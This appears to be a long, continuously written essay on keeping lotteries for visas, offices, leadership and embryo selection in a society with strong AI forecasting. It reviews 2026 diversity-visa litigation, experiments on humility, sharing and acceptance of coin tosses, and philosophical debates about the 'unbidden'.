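A government can keep the draw and still hold winners to a minimum safety standard by checking them more carefully. The killings are weak evidence against choosing immigrants by lot, because any method that admits hundreds of thousands of people, including careful selection, will eventually admit someone who commits a terrible crime.

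In October 2026 a federal judge ordered the department to open registration by 1 November. An appeals court put the order on hold three days before the deadline. The court said the department was "effectively canceling" the program and had given no explanation (Rahman 2026, *Green Card Update*), but it thought the law probably didn't protect the interests of the immigration law firm that brought the case. In a later article, Rahman describes a new lawsuit by a Russian lawyer in Los Angeles who wants to enter the lottery himself.

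By 3 December the department still hadn't announced any dates, according to Sözcü's *Green Card başvuruları bu yıl yapılacak mı?* (2026). For people hoping to enter in 2027, the delay had much the same effect as abolishing the lottery. EconoTimes' *Court Sets DV-2027 Registration Dates as Lawmaker Seeks Lottery Repeal* (2026) reports that a Texas congressman had meanwhile introduced a bill that his office said would end the program.

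### When people may ignore the coin

Even people who ask for a lottery may not follow it. The economist Steven Levitt tested this in *Heads or Tails* (2021), using a website where people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, could toss a virtual coin. The site recorded more than 20,000 tosses, and Levitt later asked people what they had done.

About 63% of respondents did what the coin indicated, but about half would have matched it by chance even if everyone had ignored it. The toss seems to have changed the decision for about one person in four. That is a large effect for a toss nobody had to follow, though it means most people did what they would have done anyway.

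In Levitt's study of people facing important decisions, those whose coin toss favored a change were happier six months later than those whose toss favored no change. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about big changes. But his volunteers were unusually undecided and had chosen to visit a site that offered a coin toss. People with an AI's forecast of both options would be undecided less often, so they would probably follow a coin less. They would also lack the faith that led the Moravians to accept a marriage lot.

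### Making the result hard to undo

A commitment device makes it harder for people to change their minds later. A constitution is the obvious one for a public lottery, because an ordinary majority can't repeal it. But a law's wording also matters. El Cronista's *Federal law still sets 55,000 visa lottery green cards a year* (2026) explains that Congress set the number of diversity visas but left the timing of registration to the secretary of state. The government can therefore delay the draw without changing the law.

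A stronger text would set the date of the draw and name an independent body to hold it if the government doesn't. It would also give the right to sue to everyone eligible to enter. Otherwise, courts may struggle to find anyone whose rights were violated, because nobody can prove that she would have won a draw that never took place.

An independent operator can prevent officials from filtering or repeating a draw, but can't make them carry out the result. Between August and September 2026, people selected in the 2026 diversity visa lottery obtained three court orders about how their applications were processed. Pulse Ghana's *DV-2026 lottery applicants take US State department back to court* (2026) reports that in November they told the court the government still hadn't sent any letters scheduling interviews. Public offices are easier to protect than visas, because the law can state that whoever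 wins the draw takes office at a set hour without anyone's approval.

Destroying information goes further, because it removes the means of choosing. A sealed program at an embryo clinic could check for a short list of fatal diseases, report only which embryos pass, and delete everything else. The parents could still avoid those diseases but would have no other predictions to guide their choice. This protection weakens as prediction gets cheaper, since the parents could more easily afford a second test elsewhere. The deleted data might also have helped a doctor treat the child later.

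All these devices face a moral objection. If someone could have prevented a foreseeable harm and didn't, she owes the victim a justification. She can't just say she had no choice if she gave up the choice herself, knowing that a case like this might arise. Suppose officials forbid their AI to use medical records, and a housing lottery then assigns a damp flat to a man with severe asthma. They can hardly justify this to him by saying that chance is good for society.

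Judges sometimes have an adequate answer to a similar complaint. Yudkowsky notes that courts follow precedent so that people can predict the legal results of their actions. A person who loses a case because of an old precedent also benefits from living under predictable law. A defender of lotteries needs a reason that the loser can share in the same way. For a public office, she could say that everyone, including the disappointed candidate, is safer when no one controls all the appointments. A serious harm is much harder to justify by appealing to the unbidden, especially if the person harmed doesn't value the unbidden.

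The size of the harm matters too. If a lottery gives a post to the candidate rated 7 instead of the one rated 9, equal chances might be worth the loss. They aren't worth a severe asthma attack, so the housing lottery should have a medical floor.

A floor rules out only the disasters people foresaw, so a lottery for serious matters probably also needs an emergency override. In the safest version, a separate body can reject a result but can't choose its replacement. Suppose there are 100 equally likely results, and the body may reject one and must then draw among the other 99. Abusing this power to help a favourite would raise the favourite's chance from 1% to only 2%. If the body could choose the replacement or keep rejecting results indefinitely, it could raise that chance to 100%. With only one rejection allowed, the second result has to stand even if it is disappointing, which people are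 more likely to accept if the floor has already removed the worst results.

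## Checking whether lotteries bring humility, acceptance and solidarity

A designer who hopes that lotteries will make people humbler can compare winners' opinions of their own ability with their actual performance, and see how much they take for themselves when nobody can stop them. These are better measures than asking people whether they feel humble, because arrogant people rarely describe themselves as arrogant. To measure solidarity, she can count the money that people give to those who lost. Support for holding a lottery and acceptance of its result need separate measures, because people can have either without the other. If she wants the draw to preserve the unbidden, she should also check whether people will leave a free forecast unread.

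### Leaders picked by quiz, by lot, or by both

The most direct test of humility took place in a laboratory in Zurich. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris*, put 864 students into groups of six and had each student answer 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became the leader. In another third, a lottery picked the leader from all six members. In the rest, the lottery picked from the top three scorers. This last method copies a rule that the University of Basel adopted in 1718 to stop powerful families from controlling its professorships.

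Each leader then chose one of four ways to pay the group:

| Option | Leader gets | Each of the other five gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| Default | 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 920 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 420 |

One unit was worth about 11 US cents. A leader who picked the last option instead of the first gained about $18 and cost the other five about $22 each. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said how a leader should divide the money. In about 97% of groups, the most popular answer was one of the first two options.

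Berger and colleagues expected a contest to bring out the worst in people who already thought too highly of themselves. They therefore looked separately at leaders who overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish or very selfish split. (The first row comes from the paper, and the other two follow from its regression results.)

| Leaders | Top scorer | Draw among top three | Draw among all six |
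|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated their score | 11 of 28 (39%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Did not | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |
| All | 15 of 48 (31%) | 13 of 48 (27%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

As Berger and colleagues predicted, overconfident leaders behaved much better after a draw among the top three than after a contest. A difference that large would arise by luck only about one time in 40. But the other leaders behaved worse after the draw, so overall the people under these leaders gained almost nothing from the lottery. The researchers set aside the other leaders' results because, on their definition, only overconfident people can show hubris. A designer has to count those results too, because a draw can select either kind of leader.

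The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect on the total. With 48 leaders per method, it was likely to detect only a very large improvement, such as a fall from 30% to 8%.

The last column gives some reason to doubt that a draw meant to humble leaders should have a low threshold. Luck was most obvious when all six members were in the draw, yet overconfident leaders were about as selfish then as after a contest. Berger and colleagues suggest that some poor scorers took advantage of their good luck.

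A better sign of humility is that fewer leaders overestimated their scores after the draw among all six (17 of 48) than after the contest (28 of 48). Berger and colleagues attribute this to weak scorers being less likely to overrate themselves, but across all 864 students, weak scorers overrated themselves slightly more. Leaders estimated their scores after learning that they had won, so winning the contest may instead have inflated their estimates. If so, the lottery did keep winners humbler. But the overconfident leaders in the three columns would then be different kinds of people, which would make the first row harder to interpret.

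Few people thought contest winners had earned the right to take more, so the leaders who did were going against what most people thought right. The researchers told another 168 people how each kind of leader was chosen and how well such leaders had scored, then asked which split was most suitable. Only 7% of those who heard about contest winners chose either selfish option.

The draws also produced less able leaders than the contests did. Contest winners had answered almost 7 more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn at random from the top three had answered about 3.5 more.

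### Whether groups do better under a random leader

A less able leader may still be good for a group if people work together better under her. Haslam and colleagues (1998), in *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, tested this with a survival task, a common teamwork exercise in business schools. Groups with randomly selected leaders did better than groups with systematically selected ones. In a second experiment, groups with random leaders also did better than groups with no leader, and their followers stuck more closely to the group's decisions. People who hadn't taken part did not expect these results. Haslam and colleagues suggest that systematically selected leaders may assert their superiority and so weaken the feeling that everyone is on the same side.

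The result depends on what the lottery replaced. *How You Select the Leader Matters* (Roberto, 2011) reports that the formal method relied on members' ratings of themselves, which tends to pick people with a high opinion of their own leadership. The lottery may therefore have looked good mainly because the alternative was poor. An optimizer that predicted how well each group would do under each leader would be much harder for a lottery to outperform.

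The leaders may have been chosen by alphabetical order of surname rather than by lottery, according to *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*, a blog post by the director of a university course on leadership. Alphabetical order is predictable, but like a draw it gives leaders no claim to merit, so the experiments still test whether leaders do better without one. *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups*, an undergraduate thesis (Marsh, 2008), cites a 2004 study by Henningsen and colleagues as further support. These results are encouraging, but two sets of experiments with small groups are weak evidence for choosing the leaders of larger groups at random.

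### Sharing money that a lottery handed out

Sandel expects people who see success as luck to share more. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, tested a version of this with 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. They hired workers online for small tasks, paired them, and assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. A participant, called a spectator, then decided whether to move any of the money to the other worker. The workers received whatever the spectator chose.

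The researchers told some spectators that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group heard that a lottery had decided but that sharing was wasteful, since each dollar for the loser would cost the winner two. The table shows how many spectators gave both workers the same amount:

| What decided the $6 | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
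| A lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| A lottery, with wasteful sharing | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Productivity | 15.3% | 35.6% |

When spectators learned that luck had decided the workers' pay, the share who divided it equally rose by about 38 percentage points in the United States and 43 in Norway. Making sharing wasteful had hardly any effect. Spectators who allowed more inequality between the workers were also more likely to say that society shouldn't aim to equalize incomes, so their choices probably reflect wider political views.

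The experimenters in this study created the luck themselves, by holding a lottery when they could have paid each worker $3. The spectators knew that a lottery had decided the outcome, and most still treated the loser as deserving a share. This is good evidence that chance doesn't have to be natural to make people share. The study doesn't show whether contrived luck has as strong an effect as natural luck, because no spectator judged a case of natural luck, such as being born with a talent. Almås and colleagues call for research on how people distinguish accidents of birth from other kinds of luck.

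A larger gap is that the spectators were giving away other people's money, while Sandel's hope concerns the winners, who would have to give up their own. The Zurich leaders did face that choice, and those chosen by lot were about as selfish overall as those who had won a contest.

Culture also affects whether people accept a lottery's result. About 29% of American spectators left the lottery winner with everything, compared with 14% of Norwegians. More educated Americans accepted more inequality than less educated ones, which fits Sandel's worry about people who have done well in a meritocracy. Education made no such difference in Norway.

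This much sharing would be only partly welcome to the designer, because people who split a cash prize equally undo the effect of the draw. They can't split a kidney or a public office, so they would have to show solidarity differently, for example by giving the loser other help.

### Fair in principle, unwelcome in a hospital

People who want to share a lottery winner's money may still object to holding a lottery. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) described a hospital with one free place in intensive care and two patients from the same car crash, a 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who caused it. One doctor wants to save the woman because she was not at fault, and another wants to save the man because he has longer to live. A third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

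Keren and Teigen asked some students which doctor they agreed with, and 59% sided with the third. They asked other students what the hospital should do, and only 17% chose to toss a coin. The researchers then varied the story, again using different students for the two questions:

| Decision | Thought the reasons equal | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care, asked what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
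| Intensive care, with two stubborn doctors | 72% | 48% |
| A kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

When little was at stake, the students were about as willing to toss a coin as to call the reasons equal. In the hospital cases, many who presumably thought neither side had the better reason still wanted a person to decide. The certainty of the loser's death doesn't fully explain this, because the share choosing the coin stayed at about 30% in another version, where a second, older unit gave the loser a 40% chance of survival.

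Students disliked the coin toss even when neither patient seemed more deserving. When both patients were middle-aged women, students rated it 3.0 for acceptability and 3.5 for fairness on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper's subtitle, "Inappropriate but fair", could therefore mislead, since the fairness rating was low too. Keren and Teigen found that people often agree that both patients should have the same chance of being saved, but dislike using a coin to decide. People were less put off by the abstract idea of using chance than by an actual coin, and a random device could be acceptable as a safeguard against a biased decision-maker.

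Some real cases fit this pattern. Keren and Teigen recount that the Michigan Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a judge who had flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. In a large 1997 Swiss survey they cite, only 26% found a lottery an acceptable way to decide where to store nuclear waste. Italy reached the 1968 European football final by winning a coin toss after a drawn match, and dislike of that result led football to replace such tosses with penalty kicks.

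People sometimes accept a lottery even when the stakes are serious. Research applicants, for example, tend to accept draws if reviewers screen the proposals first. Lotteries may be harder to accept in medicine because people expect a doctor to take responsibility for a death.

The hospital experiments probably overstate how popular a lottery would be in a society with a good optimizer. Keren and Teigen wrote their stories so that neither side had the better argument. The designer's lottery would sometimes go against the clearly better argument, and people who won't toss a coin when the arguments are equal are even less likely to accept that.

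### What the losers think

None of these experiments shows how it feels to lose a lottery instead of a contest. Keren and Teigen's students judged a story about other people. Almås and colleagues kept the workers in their main experiment from learning what they had been assigned. The closest thing to evidence is that Haslam's followers, who had been passed over as leaders, kept more closely to their group's decision when the leader was chosen at random.

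A lottery could make losing easier or harder to accept. A loser has less reason to think badly of herself after a lottery than after a contest, especially when nobody can rank the candidates. But she can't do anything to improve her chances next time, and if she was rated above a winner, she may feel cheated. That resentment should grow as predictions improve, and the public may share it, as in the Dutch outcry over medical school places.

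### Choosing not to know

People seem much more comfortable with chance when it means not knowing what will happen. For *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) had 1,016 Germans interviewed at home. About 88% didn't want to know when they would die, 90% didn't want to know when their partner would, and 87% of those imagining themselves newly married didn't want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. A second survey covered 1,002 people in Spain. For pleasant or exciting matters, such as the sex of an unborn child, the Christmas presents they would get or the result of a recorded football match, between 40% and 70% preferred not to know. About 1% of participants wanted to know everything.

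Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain this by regret. Suppose a woman of 50 could learn when she will die. Hearing that she will die young would make her life worse by 50 points, and hearing that she will live long would make it better by 20. She risks 50 points of regret if she asks, but only 20 points' worth of missed good news if she doesn't, so she won't ask if she wants to avoid the larger regret. For a woman of 20, death is so far off that the figures might be 10 points each way, and she would have no preference. They therefore predict that people will be less likely to want to know as an event comes closer.

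The same calculation applies to surprises, except that people are avoiding the loss of suspense rather than bad news. That kind of ignorance is closer to the openness to the unbidden that May described, because people keep it so that they can enjoy what comes.

These answers make it plausible that many people would accept a draw whose forecasts stay sealed. But the forecasts were hypothetical, which makes them easier to turn down than real ones. In studies of actual medical tests, typically only 10% to 30% of people have declined them. In Canada, about 10% of adults with a family history of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, chose not to take a predictive test. In Malawi, 20% of adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their test results, even when researchers offered them money to find out.

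People can also refuse a forecast without wanting the outcome left to chance. A man who doesn't want to know when he will die might be delighted if an AI quietly arranged for him to live another twenty years. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked only about forecasts, whereas a couple who draw at random among their embryos have to give up the choice as well as the forecast.

### A better test

The Zurich students spent 45 minutes in a laboratory and earned about $30, and the spectators in the United States and Norway had $6 to divide. A lottery held every year might affect people differently. They could get used to it and stop thinking about luck, or become more modest as they keep seeing good people lose. The participants had also never watched a lottery pass over a known better choice year after year, which the designer is asking people to accept. Random roommates live together for longer,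 and Levitt followed people for six months after a coin toss, but neither group had reliable forecasts of what they were giving up.

A study that filled this gap could use ordinary workplaces. Suppose 180 of them each appoint two team leaders a year for one-year terms, and a forecasting system rates every candidate who meets a minimum standard. All the workplaces first agree to accept any of four methods, and the researchers then assign 45 to each at random:

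| Method | Who becomes leader | Who sees the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Best | The top-rated candidate | Everyone |
| Open draw | A random qualified candidate | Everyone |
| Sealed draw | A random qualified candidate | Nobody, unless they ask |
| Choice | A candidate picked by a manager | Only the manager |

The managers would have to pick leaders with the same mix of high and low ratings as the sealed draws produce. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding to the lottery or to having less able leaders. Comparing the sealed and open draws would show whether seeing the better option spoils the effect. Comparing the open draw with the first method would show how much the lottery lowers performance and whether it brings any benefit in return.

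The study should last at least five years. Each leader would take a skills test, guess her own score, and divide a real bonus between herself and her team. Everyone could give part of their pay to a fund for candidates who missed out. The researchers would count how many losing candidates complained, resigned or applied again, and how many people in the sealed draws asked to see the ratings. Each workplace would vote every year on whether to keep its method, though the result wouldn't take effect until the study ended.

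Detecting a fall in selfish choices from 30% to 20% would take about 290 leaders per method if each leader's choices were independent. Leaders in the same workplace probably influence each other, so a safer figure is about 420. Five years would provide 450. To find out whether the effect grew or faded, the researchers would need more workplaces, because the 90 leaders per method added each year are too few to measure the effect year by year.

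Dutch medical schools could run a cheaper version now that the law allows them to hold lotteries again. A school could randomly divide its qualified applicants into two groups, fill half its places by selection from one group and half by lottery from the other, and tell all the students how they got in. Researchers could then compare the two sets of students throughout their training, and compare the two sets of rejected applicants as well. Those applicants would be the first people in any of these studies to say what losing was like.

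Before either study begins, the designer should write down which results would change her mind. For example, if leaders chosen by lot take as much of the bonus in the fifth year as top-rated leaders do, she should stop giving humility as a reason for the draw.

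## Judging whether chance kept on purpose is still unbidden

Imagine four couples in a society where clinics can accurately score embryos for a mix of health and talent. Family A conceives without any testing. The other three each have ten healthy embryos with the same set of scores: 52, 55, 58, 61, 63, 66, 70, 74, 79 and 92. Family B looks at the scores and then draws one embryo at random. Family C discards the five lowest and draws from the rest. Family D picks the 92.

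The families differ on each of the three things that people mean by "chance":

| Family | Did anyone select the embryo? | Did the parents know its score? | Did anyone arrange the situation? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | 67 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 67 |
| C | Partly | Yes | Yes | 76 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 92 |

(The figure for Family A assumes that its possible children resemble the other families' embryos.)

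Both families' children are unbidden if the word means only that nobody selected the result. If it also means that nobody foresaw or arranged the result, only Family A's child qualifies. Unlike a couple in 1950, though, Family A could have gone to the clinic and decided not to. In a society with such clinics, having a child without one is also keeping chance on purpose.

### What each family gives up

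Family D gives up much of the surprise, and the parents can no longer say they had nothing to do with their daughter's talents, though they had less to do with them than it seems. Each parent can pass on about 8.4 million combinations of chromosomes, so a couple could have at least 70 trillion genetically different children. That is 46 bits of chance, and choosing one embryo out of ten removes only 3.3 of them. But the parents chose the embryo for the traits they cared about most, so their daughter may still feel that they ordered her.

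Family C can no longer say that it would have welcomed any of the ten. Its cut-off raises the average score by about 9 points, more than a third of the gap between Families B and D. But the parents have to defend the cut-off, and it isn't obvious why they should welcome a 66 but not a 63.

Family B learns its embryos' scores. If it draws the embryo that scored 55, the parents know that eight of the other nine scored higher, whereas Family A could have a very similar child and never make the comparison. Hauskeller explains the harm with Voltaire's line that the better is the enemy of the good. When people compare a good thing with a better one, the good thing starts to look bad. He quotes Bostrom's prediction that posthumans will enjoy music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, and answers that Mozart's music is good in itself, whatever comes later. The same is surely true of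 a child with a score of 55. Her parents may know this and still think about the embryo that scored 92. They could avoid the comparison by having the clinic make the draw and delete the scores unread.

It is harder to say what the children lose. Family B's daughter might ask why her parents didn't choose a better embryo. They can reply that this wouldn't have helped her, because a different child would have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It implies that none of the four children can say her parents' method made her worse off, as long as her life is worth living. Any loss must be in how she and her parents regard each other. Family D's daughter may suspect that her parents wanted the score more than they wanted her, though she might just as easily enjoy having been chosen. Family C's daughter knows that her parents would have discarded her embryo if it had ranked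 among the lowest five.

### Whether a draw expresses the drive to mastery

Sandel objected that selecting children expresses a drive to mastery, and a carefully managed lottery may express the same drive. Family B's parents went to a clinic, measured all ten embryos and set the odds, giving up control only over the last step.

Family B could answer that they wanted humility rather than mastery, but a good motive may not be enough. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected to Sandel that people who promote enhancement don't normally want mastery, and that a bad motive wouldn't make enhancement impermissible anyway. Hauskeller replies that Sandel is asking whether enhancement is wise, not whether it is permissible. He adds that people can express the drive to mastery while acting from other motives, because it is a habit of mind that runs through a whole society. If this reply answers Kamm's objection,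 it also means that Family B can't defend their choice by their intentions alone.

A better sign of the drive to mastery is how a family would respond to a result it disliked. If Family B would redraw after any score below 66, it is in effect Family C. Similarly, an AI that would override some results makes a draw less random, even if it never has to intervene. If Family B would accept the 52, it is hard to see what it has mastered.

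The charge of seeking mastery fits the designer better than the family, because she decides how much chance millions of other people will live with. The philosopher Guy Kahane makes a similar argument against Sandel in *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011). He denies that the value of the unbidden can support Sandel's objection, and argues that some opposition to enhancement is more likely to express a drive to mastery than enhancement is. A law that forced every couple to draw at random would be a good example of such opposition. The designer can avoid most of this charge by letting couples decline the draw.

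### Trying to become humble

Jon Elster raises a different problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He argues that some states of mind are essentially by-products, which people can reach only while aiming at something else. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, keeps a person awake. Humility seems to be similar, so if Family B's parents draw an embryo in order to become humble, they may instead become proud of their humility.

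This is a problem for the attitudes that chance is supposed to encourage, but not for the draw itself. A clinic that sets out to provide an unselected embryo can do so every time, but it can't make the parents grateful for whatever they get.

People can become humbler indirectly, much as an insomniac can sometimes get to sleep by reading a dull book. If a town fills its council by lot to stop any faction from controlling it, the winners may become more modest without trying to. It also helps if someone else does the trying. A father can try to get his baby to sleep and succeed, even though the same effort would keep him awake if he were trying to fall asleep himself. A designer might likewise use a lottery to make other people humbler. She can let them know that luck decided, but she probably shouldn't tell them that the lottery is meant to improve them.

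Family B has neither advantage, because its draw has no other purpose and the parents who run it are the people it is supposed to change.

### Things people can't control

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *The Uncontrollability of the World* that when people make something fully controllable, it no longer moves them. The first snowfall of winter moves people partly because nobody can make it happen.

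In *On green*, Carlsmith describes a similar loss in a future with very powerful AI. He takes the colour green from a card game, where it stands for nature and acceptance. One of his examples of green restraint is a wizard in an Ursula Le Guin novel who lets the rain fall, though other wizards keep it off by magic.

People usually defend this kind of restraint by saying that we know too little to interfere, that interfering would violate someone's rights, or that we are too weak to succeed. Advanced AI might remove much of the ignorance and the weakness. Carlsmith thinks one reason for restraint would remain, the joy people take in meeting something they haven't mastered. His main example is love, because we love someone outside ourselves who can surprise us. He asks what love would be if people could design their lovers.

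Raising their daughter would soon reassure the parents in Family D if they worried about that question, because a two-year-old with a score of 92 will still refuse to wear shoes. Daston calls the birth and care of a child "that great randomizer of human affairs", and picking an embryo doesn't change this. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues more generally, against Sandel, that lack of control is a permanent part of human life, so even extreme enhancement would leave plenty of occasions for sensing giftedness.

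Hauskeller has two replies to Buchanan. The first is that many supporters of enhancement hope for complete control over nature, and they lose a major reason for enhancement if they can't have it. This is weak, because someone who wants a better memory doesn't need complete control. The second is that the occasions will do people little good if their trust in control makes them less inclined to notice them. That could well be true, but it is a psychological prediction that he supports with argument rather than measurements.

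On Rosa's and Carlsmith's view, a lottery is not a very good source of surprise. People know when it will take place and everything they might win. Family B doesn't know which embryo it will get, but it knows it will be one of the ten. The child will surprise her parents far more than the draw did, as she would in any of the four families.

Carlsmith does not conclude that a controlled future would be worse overall. He guesses that much of the future's value lies in radical changes, and thinks that the wrong sort of green could lead people "catastrophically astray". He retells a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a wizard defends the balance of nature, and his enemy answers that wizards talk about balance only when they don't want to bother helping. That would be a fair reply if the wizard had let rain cause a flood, but a much weaker one if the rain had only spoiled a picnic.

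A commenter on the essay suggests that love of green is simply a value that some people have and others, including the commenter, lack. If so, a designer can't expect to persuade everyone by argument, which is another reason to let families choose their own method.

### Restored nature

In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot considers a company that wants to mine a landscape and promises to restore it afterwards. He argues that even a perfect restoration would lack some of the original's value, as a perfect forgery lacks some of the value of the painting it copies. In both cases, part of the value depends on how the thing came to exist.

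A society that eliminates chance and then puts some back by lottery resembles the mining company. Better randomness wouldn't answer Elliot's objection, which is about who arranged the situation. Even if Family B used a quantum device that nobody could predict, there would still be a clinic, a list and an appointment.

But it isn't clear what is supposed to have lost its value. A girl born after a draw is worth no less than a girl born without one, and the draw is genuine chance, just as a referee's coin toss is. Family B does lack a history in which a couple has a child and nobody manages the process. People can reasonably care about that, as they care whether a forest is ancient or was planted last century.

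Carlsmith gives some reasons not to put too much weight on this. If "nature" means everything that exists, then styrofoam is as natural as a redwood, and nature can't guide any choice. If it means whatever happens when we don't interfere, we can ask why we should defer to it, especially if we imagine, as he suggests, that a coin toss had determined the default. Family A's case is close to this, because conception shuffles the parents' genes more or less at random. Family A therefore defers to one random process and Family B to another. The older process has a longer record, which is a reason to trust it but not to think its results mean more.

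### Gifts without a giver

People who thought that God decided lots had no doubt about who gave the winner her prize. The English minister John Robinson wrote in 1625 that anyone who casts a lot appeals to God "as to an absolute Lord", according to Reformed Books Online's *On Lots, Gambling, Dice, Games & Using Free & Contingent Causes*. Many theologians since Augustine had disliked the practice because, as Daston explains, they thought that people who used lots to discover God's will were forcing him to overrule chance, which they called tempting God.

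Thomas Gataker, another English clergyman, answered a minister named James Balmford, who had condemned cards and other games of chance as unlawful, in *Of the nature and vse of lots* (1619). According to *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?*, Gataker distinguished gambling, ordinary lots that decide who gets what, and lots in which God deliberately intervened. He strongly opposed treating the ordinary ones as divinely authorised. Jordan (2022), in *Chance, Lots, and Games*, describes Gataker's view as a more naturalistic alternative to the supernatural accounts of the time.

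Balmford answered in print, and Gataker replied in *A Just Defence of Certain Passages in a former Treatise* (1623), which opens with a letter from his friend Daniel Featley. Featley asks what the fall of a die has that the fall of a quoit or the landing of an arrow lacks. He thinks God's providence is equally present in all three, so there are no grounds for seeing a special act of God in the die.

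If Gataker and Featley are right, nobody in particular gives Family B its embryo. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan thinks Sandel's language of gifts makes no sense without a giver. Hauskeller disagrees, and lists conditions for being a gift that don't require anyone to have given it. A gift has to be good, or at least seem good to the person who receives it. She can't have had a right to it or earned it. She gets to keep it, unlike a loan, though she ought to take care of it.

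Hauskeller adds that people are often grateful for their health, or for being alive, without having anybody in mind. He thinks this impersonal gratitude is more basic than gratitude to other people, since someone who had never appreciated the good things in life couldn't appreciate a present either. He concedes that there may be something in G. K. Chesterton's remark that an atheist's worst moment is feeling thankful and having nobody to thank.

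By Hauskeller's standards, the children of Families A and B are gifts. Family C insisted on a score of at least 66 but can regard anything above that as a gift. Family D is the doubtful case because it got what it went to the clinic for.

His standards also partly answer the bioethicist Leon Kass, who objected that nature gives us smallpox and malaria as well. These aren't gifts by his standards, because they do us no good, so a lottery can exclude fatal diseases without contradicting the idea of giftedness. But Kass's main complaint was that we can't use the idea to decide what to accept and what to change. Hauskeller's distinction helps only after we have decided what is good, and Family C could say that a low score isn't a gift either.

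Losing the giver also has an advantage, because if God decides every lot, then someone selected the result. Kahane similarly argues that openness to the unbidden isn't fully compatible with belief in God. Daston mentions that the gambling gods of Hinduism routinely cheat because the stakes are too high to leave to chance. A result is unselected only if nobody controls it, which also means there is nobody to thank for it.

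### Choosing a rule and choosing its results

Family B's simplest defence is that choosing a rule is different from choosing its results. The parents gave each embryo a one-in-ten chance and didn't choose the 55. If they had, they would need to give their friends a very different explanation.

This defence is weaker for the person who sets the rule for everybody. Suppose 1,000 families follow Family B's example. About 100 of them will draw their lowest-scoring embryo, and the number will rarely be below 80 or above 120. A designer who promotes the rule knows this beforehand, so she in effect selects how many families get that result, though not which ones. She can truthfully tell a family that nobody chose its child, but she still has to defend an average score of 67 when 92 was available.

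Carlsmith takes up another writer's comparison of the future to a garden. A gardener sows and weeds, then lets things grow, and she can be delighted by what comes up even though she dug the bed herself. Weeding is part of gardening, but Family C is more like a gardener who pulls up half of her healthy seedlings for being a little short. A family that discarded only an embryo with a fatal disease would be a better match for the first gardener.

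### Obstacles people set for themselves

The philosopher Bernard Suits defended self-imposed difficulty in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could walk up to the hole and drop the ball in. She agrees to use a club instead, and bunker sand is just as hard to play from as if she had no choice. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* makes the same point about Everest. Someone could take a helicopter to the summit, but everyone knows this is cheating.

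Bostrom's "artificial purpose", in which AI sets people tasks to keep them engaged, depends on this idea. Some people want a stronger purpose, in which their effort makes a difference to someone. Astral Codex Ten describes one of Bostrom's solutions, in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky, understandably, since the sadness exists only so that the climber can relieve it. Family B's draw doesn't have this fault, because a child's temperament and talents will matter to her and her parents whether or not anyone wanted practice at acceptance.

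Self-imposed chance can still fail if people know too much. The reviewer imagines a computer that predicts from a person's genes and training plan exactly how much she will be able to lift in two years. The weights would be as heavy as ever, but a competition would have little point. Similarly, if an embryo's score predicted a whole life in detail, Family B would have no suspense left after the draw.

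Chance kept on purpose can also fail to be unbidden if people can escape the result. Bostrom briefly mentions zones without any of utopia's protections, where a climber who falls could die. The reviewer asks what should happen if she lies dying in a crevasse and calls for help. If rescuers always come, she was never in much danger, but if they stay away, they let someone die because of a preference she no longer has. The reviewer suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but leaves open whether the law should allow zones without one.

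Nobody can undo Family B's draw once the child is born, so it easily passes this test. The commitment is more serious than in a game, and more troubling, because the child has to live with the result and never agreed to the draw.

Some people may not need obstacles. Bostrom suggests that a person could have a meaningful life by loving and appreciating what is good around her, even if a machine could do everything her efforts achieve. Parents who appreciate their child in this way don't need to have struggled for her or selected her by lot.

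### A child nobody designed

The best argument for Family B concerns the child. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries that someone whose parents programmed her genes may find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her own life. Hauskeller mentions the problem in a footnote. People who say that humanity will choose what it becomes usually mean that some people will choose what others become.

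Suppose the clinic's score rewards musical talent. Family D's daughter hates the piano, and she knows that her parents picked her embryo partly for a talent she doesn't want to use. Family B's daughter may have the same talent and also hate the piano, but nobody intended her to have it. Family C's daughter is in between, because her parents insisted on a minimum score and left the rest to chance.

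Carlsmith makes a point about God that limits this argument. In an old story, God could have controlled everything but instead made creatures free to love him or turn away. Carlsmith replies that these creatures still don't author themselves, because if God doesn't determine their values, some other process will, such as a random-number generator. Likewise, the draw keeps the parents in Family B from designing their daughter, but it doesn't let her choose her own genes or give her any more control over who she is.

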